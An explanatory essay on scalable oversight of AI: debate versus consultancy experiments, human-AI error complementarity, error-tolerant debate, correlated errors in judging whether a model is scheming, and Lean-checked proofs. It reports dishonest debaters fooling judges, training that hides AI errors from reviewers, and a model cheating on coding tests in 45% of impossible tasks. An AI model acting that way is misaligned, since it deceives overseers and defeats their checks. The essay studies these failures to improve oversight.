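In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two copies of a model try to persuade a judge. One argues that a function works, and the other argues that it fails. In each round, both write an argument after reading the other's earlier arguments. After a few rounds, the judge decides which copy is right. If one copy calls the function safe, the other can point to the line that creates the shared list, and the judge only has to check that line. The method depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose, and systematic errors by the judge could still let a dishonest debater win.

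Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer the researchers assigned. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, so someone who always believes the adviser scores 50%.

Early results depended on what the debaters knew. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about QuALITY's long stories. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate did better than consultancy when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the judges' mistakes in consultancy to the adviser obscuring the relevant evidence. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models also helped weaker judges in this setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.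 That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when nothing was hidden from language-model judges, they did not consistently do better with debate than when answering directly. Part of the benefit may therefore come from learning what is in a hidden text, which doesn't help an annotator who can already see all the code but doesn't understand it.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about the disease and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the adviser, and each method had 448 sessions. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after. Splitting the consultancy sessions by whether the adviser was right gives a very different picture:

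| Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63% | 70% |
| One adviser, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One adviser, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

The adviser was persuasive whether or not it was right. If it had been right 75% of the time and people had responded the same way, people would have scored 0.75 × 84% + 0.25 × 37% = 72%, slightly more than with debate. Trusting the adviser completely would have given them 75%. Debate leads to higher accuracy than a single adviser only if the adviser is right less than about 70% of the time, but it protects people far more when the adviser is wrong. A team that worries about rare but serious errors might reasonably prefer debate even if it lowers average accuracy.

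Prior beliefs also mattered. People with mainstream views were right 15 percentage points more often after debate than after consultancy. For sceptics, the difference was about five points and could have been due to chance.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest experiment, which involved 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. In the basic debate condition, each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

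That is a significant improvement, but the final score of 57.6% is low. With only about 90 people in the debate condition, it is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate condition also started about ten points lower, so the two conditions differ by only nine points in final accuracy, which is within the range of chance for groups this small. Five commercial models got between 85% and 93% of the same questions right when Carro and colleagues asked them directly, so people would have been right much more often if they had simply accepted one of these models' answers.

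Supporters of debate can reply that it is meant to supervise models that might deliberately mislead people, so nobody should assume the model can be trusted. This is a good reason to measure performance separately when the model argues for a falsehood, as both experiments allow. The comparison with simply trusting the model is still needed, because debate may add errors as well as remove them when a team has other evidence that the model is reliable on a particular kind of question.

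Combining several people's judgements helped more than letting them talk. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read debates and weighted their votes by confidence, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. People who discussed the question after reading a debate were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Discussion also didn't increase agreement among the AI safety researchers who judged proposals for TASTE. People were more accurate when they were confident. Across the debate and discussion conditions, they were right 61% of the time after reading a debate, but 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only 28% of judgements met that threshold, so a team could use it to decide which judgements to check again, but not to avoid checking.

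Replacing the human judge with a weaker model gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%.

### When people and AI make different mistakes

Most of these results seem to suggest that people should leave judging to the better model. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But the combination did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI to begin with. The strongest argument for assistance is that people may be better on an identifiable set of items even when a model is better overall.

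One video in EduPanel's test shows how human and AI errors can differ. The video placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division, and all 12 raters accepted this as essentially correct. The AI judge caught the mistake, although it was generally too lenient on criteria that required looking at the picture.

Jain and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, used such differences. They had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from answers by the model Gemini. The system searched the web, selected quotations and decided whether each sentence was accurate. It did this 50 times per sentence. The researchers took the most common verdict as the system's answer, and the share of valid runs that gave this verdict as its confidence.

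The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for their majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the human majority was right 71.3% of the time. Using people's verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of showing people the AI's work. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 doubtful sentences for some of these ways.

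| What people saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than without help |
| The same material arguing for each verdict | No significant change | No significant change |

The full explanation helped people most when the AI was right, but misled them when it was wrong. Bridgers (2024) warns in *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the same project, that an overall average can hide this kind of overtrust. Showing two opposing explanations avoided the problem but didn't help, perhaps because people had twice as much to read and ignored it. When people saw only the search results and quotations, they benefited from the AI's research but had to reach their own conclusion. Their accuracy improved when the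 AI's verdict was right and didn't fall when it was wrong.

When several people used this evidence, their majority vote was right on 84.5% of the doubtful sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the rest brought overall accuracy to 91.3% and removed nearly 30% of the errors the AI would have made alone. People judged only the sentences on which they already had an advantage over the AI, so the AI's help did not have to make them better than the AI on every sentence.

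The gain may be smaller elsewhere. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy. Some people in the last experiment had taken part before, so practice may explain part of their improvement. Human raters supplied the reference answers, so any mistakes they shared with the participants would count as correct. As with other ways of routing items by confidence, people never see the AI's confident mistakes.

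### Whether the benefit lasts

Help that improves some people's judgments can make more practised people less accurate. When Jain and colleagues repeated their test with people who had more practice, individual accuracy without help was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. The search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing people the AI's verdict and confidence as well made them less accurate on the doubtful sentences. Dividing the work between people and the AI still helped, and overall accuracy reached 90.3%.

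A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be harder to spot. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that training pressure concentrates an AI's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch, which is also why training on human approval can produce persuasive wrong answers. Suppose a model improves from 75% to 95% accuracy, and the share of its errors that people correct falls from 37.5% to 20%. People would then correct one of the model's five errors in every 100 answers. To do better than trusting the model, they would have to wrongly overrule fewer than one of its 95 right answers.

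A 2025 study by Joshua Engels and colleagues provides some evidence that oversight succeeds less often as the supervised system becomes stronger. They studied four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), success rates fell in all four games, though debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability.

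The programming team should therefore repeat its tests with each new model and include programs of different difficulty. It also needs enough wrong answers to measure how often people catch them. If the model is right on 95% of 200 functions, only ten are wrong, and a catch rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 30 points. The team can add functions the model gets wrong and weight the results to match normal use. But annotators who see many errors may become more suspicious than they are at work, so the team should also run some sessions with the usual share of errors.

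An annotator can reach the correct verdict without understanding the problem. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) notes that most experiments check only whether judges reach the right verdict, and it provides solutions in which experts have marked the actual errors. If Ana rejects the function with the shared list because its variable names are confusing, she gets credit for a correct judgement but will still approve the same bug in a function with clear names.

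## Designing oversight that tolerates human error

People will get some questions wrong even with an AI model's help. Some researchers therefore try to design procedures that still reach the right conclusion.

### Splitting a hard question into small ones

Suppose a model writes a 2,000-line program, and no annotator on the programming team can tell whether it works. But the program consists of 100 short functions, and an annotator can check each one in ten minutes. If the program works whenever all its functions do, the team can check the functions one by one instead of judging the whole program at once.

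Two proposals from 2018 build on this idea. In iterated amplification, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, a person answers a hard question with help from copies of a model, which answer smaller questions. The developers train the model to give the resulting answers by itself, then use the improved model to help with harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, by Jan Leike and colleagues, models trained on easier tasks help people evaluate work on harder ones.

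When a conclusion depends on every small answer, mistakes add up quickly. If each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake among 100 answers is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

If annotators' errors are random, taking a majority vote removes most of them. An annotator who is wrong on 1% of questions has a 63% chance of making at least one mistake in 100. A majority of three such annotators is wrong on only 0.03% of questions, which cuts that chance to 3%. Annotators who are right only 80% of the time can get it below 1%, but the team would need 31 labels per question. If each question has a 1% chance of being one that everybody gets wrong, the chance of at least one mistake stays at 63% however many labels the team collects.

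Debate reduces the number of questions people have to answer. One copy of the model (the opponent) argues against the program by naming one function, which another copy (the proponent) has to defend. An annotator checks only that function. If the program has a broken function, the opponent can name it and will lose only if the annotator wrongly approves it. But if the program works, a dishonest opponent can look for a function that annotators wrongly believe to be broken. If each function has a 1% chance of fooling them, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 will. A systematic error therefore does as much damage as before, because the debaters choose which function the annotator checks.

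The opponent may also know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the mistake. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cites experiments with human participants at OpenAI, published in 2020, in which dishonest debaters could win with arguments whose flaws were hard to find. If one of 100 steps is false and the opponent has to guess which, it will be right 1% of the time. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out the conditions under which a new version, prover-estimator debate, avoids this problem, but nobody had tested it when AISI published its research agenda.

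### Letting the opponent overrule people

Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, proposes a form of debate for cases where people are wrong about some questions and nobody knows which ones. He assumes that

Pr(people answer x wrongly) ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ

Here μ is a distribution specifying how often each possible question comes up, and ε is a small share such as 1%. The opponent chooses a set of questions that makes up at most ε of μ. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, the opponent, but not the proponent, may replace people's answer with any other.

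Suppose people answer 0.5% of questions wrongly and ε is 1%. An honest opponent can replace all of those wrong answers with the right ones, so the debate goes as it would if people never made mistakes. If the proponent defends a program in which Python shares a default list between calls, and the annotators see nothing wrong with that, the opponent can overrule them. The opponent must know which questions people get wrong, but a capable model might know this even when no person does.

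But some true claims will also lose, because a dishonest opponent can overrule correct answers. If both debaters have unlimited ability, the proponent wins only when it has an argument that would survive errors on any ε fraction of the questions.

The argument about 100 functions would fail, because if the 100 questions make up all of μ, an ε of 1% lets the opponent overrule one answer, and one is enough. Asking more questions about each function wouldn't help. If annotators answered 15 different questions about each function and the majority decided whether it works, the opponent would have to overrule eight answers to get one function judged broken, but could overrule 15, which is 1% of the 1,500 questions. For a program with 20 functions, there would be 300 questions and the opponent could overrule only three, so the argument would survive. Once an argument has more than about 1/(2ε) parts,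 which is 50 here, adding questions about each part no longer protects it.

In practice, the opponent can't list every question it would overrule. Irving suggests saving a copy of the opponent when the debate starts and asking the copy about each question as it comes up. The team resets the copy every time so that it can't adapt its choices to the course of the debate. The team tests the copy on questions drawn from μ to check that it stays within its allowance. If it overrules none of 300, it probably overrules fewer than 1% of such questions overall. Irving acknowledges that the copy would need to have worked out a lot in advance, which could be very hard, and that it is less clear what happens when the debaters have limited ability.

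### Which questions the error rate covers

The distribution μ could describe the questions people normally get or the questions that trained debaters put to them. The two may be very different, because debaters learn which questions help them win. Suppose 0.5% of ordinary questions about code concern default values, and people get 90% of those wrong and everything else right. They then get 0.45% of ordinary questions wrong. If the debaters steer 60% of debates towards default values, people will get 54% of debates wrong.

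If the team measures ε over ordinary questions, people are wrong at most 1% of the time, as assumed, and an honest opponent can correct every mistake. But a dishonest opponent can overrule every answer about default values, including the correct ones, so the proponent will struggle to establish anything in most debates. If the team measures ε over the debaters' questions, the opponent can overrule only 1% of the answers, which is far too few to correct people who are wrong 54% of the time.

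Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, described a more extreme version of the problem with a broad μ in a comment on Irving's post. He imagined replacing people with an oracle that knows whether any computer program will eventually stop, and measuring ε over all programs. In a debate about one program, the relevant answers would be a tiny share of the total, so the opponent could overrule them all. The proponent could then win only by proving its claim without the oracle. Dai wasn't sure how relevant the analogy was, and Irving's reply didn't address it. The analogy seems to apply whenever the opponent chooses what to overrule after seeing the claim, as in Irving's design.

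A narrower μ avoids this, and the team can always record trained debaters' debates to find out what they ask. Experts could then check people's answers to a sample of those questions. The team would have to repeat the check after each round of training, since the debaters' questions may change.

### Whether anyone can measure ε

Dai also asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no known true answer to compare with people's answers. Irving replied that in some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time can produce more accurate answers, and the difference gives some indication of ε, provided the team also knows μ. Otherwise, he suggested, developers could raise ε until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it slightly, though he said this option "isn't amazing".

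The first reply works for errors that come from haste or missing knowledge, but if the larger team shares the original annotators' false belief, the estimate of ε will be too low. The second reply doesn't measure human error. Suppose people are wrong on 3% of questions, but the system becomes useless when ε is above 1%. The developers would then choose a value just under 1%, and they would have no sign that it was too small. This is still better than the ε of zero that ordinary debate assumes.

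The error rate may not be fixed either. Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, pointed out that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and that manipulation tends to push their mistakes in a particular direction. A debater could therefore raise the share of wrong answers through how it argues as well as which questions it chooses.

### When the small questions still need judgement

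Irving's proposal requires each small question to have a right answer. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a May 2026 position paper by Aleksandr Bowkis, Irving and others at AISI, concerns questions for which this may not help much. It discusses plans to have AI agents research whether the next, more capable model is safe. Someone then has to combine the results into one estimate of the chance that the new model is scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals.

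One of the smaller questions might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next model. Experts can disagree about this, and if they misjudge it, a safety assessment that relies on the experiment may be worthless. The paper criticises existing methods for assuming that one person can answer each small question clearly and correctly. It still supports splitting a question if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but leaves open whether they are in safety research. TASTE gives some reason to doubt it. The researchers in that study only had to compare short proposals, yet in most cases their agreement was no better than chance.

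Even if every small answer is sound, combining them can lead to a wrong conclusion. The paper describes a hypothetical case in which ten studies each suggest that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the team initially thinks scheming is as likely as not, and each study has a 90% chance of a reassuring result if the model isn't scheming and a 30% chance if it is. If the studies are independent, each reassuring result triples the odds that the model isn't scheming, and all ten raise them to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1.

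Now suppose the shared theory has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case a scheming model would also produce reassuring results 90% of the time. The odds are then only about

1/0.2 = 5 to 1

This leaves a 17% chance that the model is scheming, which ninety more studies based on the same theory would not reduce. Like labels with correlated errors, each extra study adds less information than it seems to.

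A team could allow for the shared assumptions it knew about, but it may not know about all of them. The agents that produce the research may share training data and weights, and the people who review it may share biases. According to the paper, the studies in a group can be dependent even if every pair is independent, so comparing studies in pairs won't find every link. Having an agent pick out a few key studies would make the links simpler, but the team would have to trust the agent's choice.

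The paper also suggests having an agent carry out a few new studies that capture what the whole body of research found. Developers would score the new studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them alone. People would have less to check, but a new study that accurately summarised the old ones would also repeat their shared mistakes. The paper reports no experiments, so it gives no estimate of how often shared assumptions lead safety research to wrong conclusions.

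### Tests and computer-checked proofs

For some tasks, the team can ask people to describe what correct work would look like and have a computer check it, instead of asking them to judge the work themselves. For the function that removes duplicates, an annotator could specify that the output should contain each entry once, in order of first appearance. A computer can then test the function on thousands of lists. An annotator can write this requirement without knowing about shared default values, and the tests can expose the bug if they call the function more than once.

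Tests cover only the inputs someone thought to try, and models sometimes cheat on them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts at impossible coding tasks. A model can't honestly pass the tests for such tasks, so the rate on ordinary tasks is probably much lower. Teams should still keep some tests where the model can't see or change them.

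A mathematical proof can cover every possible input. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, both the statement of a theorem and its proof are code, and a program checks that every step follows from the rules. Nobody has to read the steps, so human errors can't add up over a long proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog, reports that Lean has had a bug that let it accept invalid proofs. Developers can fix such a bug and run the proofs again, but it is much harder to correct a false belief that thousands of annotators share.

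People still have to check that the statement means what they think it means. Suppose the team asks for a proof only that the function's output contains no duplicates. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does.

Xena gives the example of a faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the theorem is false if stated for all natural numbers, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would discover that mistake when nobody managed to prove the statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because it can still be proved.

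Checking a statement can also take a lot of work. In October 2026 the company Axiom published a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries. According to a post on Xena, the definitions that give the statement its meaning take up about 5,600 lines of code, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups. If each of those definitions had an independent 1% chance of containing an unnoticed error, there would be a 23% chance that at least one was wrong. In this case, the proof is evidence that the definitions are correct, since leaving out a group or defining one wrongly would probably make the theorem false.

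Readers can also mistake what a proof is about. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 theorems in October, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered every main result, but someone who saw only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume that it did. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of research translated into Lean, warns users that people still need to check whether its formal statements match the original papers.

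### What experts still had to judge about the Yang–Mills proof

In late October 2026 OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. Physicists use this kind of theory to describe the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026) calls its existence a longstanding problem in mathematical physics. Proving existence requires constructing a mathematical object with all the properties the theory should have.

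Five experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross, examined the proof. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explain in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that a computer could settle whether the formal proof was valid. The hard question was whether it proved the theorem OpenAI had announced. On 3 November, Douglas and colleagues were still checking that the definitions and the statement of the problem matched those physicists and mathematicians normally use.

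The committee found that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the object was Yang–Mills theory. Checking the proof in Lean could not have revealed this problem, because the proof of the weaker theorem was valid. The committee wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's submission passed them. The committee also concluded that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work that the construction builds on.

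The five experts could share a mistaken idea of what counts as Yang–Mills theory, just as annotators can share a mistaken idea about Python. But they had far less to judge than if they had been verifying the whole argument, and other physicists can now examine the same definitions. The committee at first kept the proof materials private while it reviewed them, which caused a good deal of controversy and prevented outsiders from looking for mistakes that all five experts might have missed. On 25 November, the committee released all the OpenAI material it was still holding and marked each item as unassessed.

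This approach needs a question that someone can state precisely. Physicists have definitions of Yang–Mills theory to compare with the Lean code, though a proof that the theory exists can't show that it describes nature. Kagan-Kans (2026) points out in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that physics also depends on experiment, and that some of its biggest questions are very open. The question of whether a model is scheming is even harder to put into a form that a computer could check. Developers can prove things about a model's code or test its behaviour in a simulation, but someone still has to judge how well the results predict what the model will do once people rely on it.
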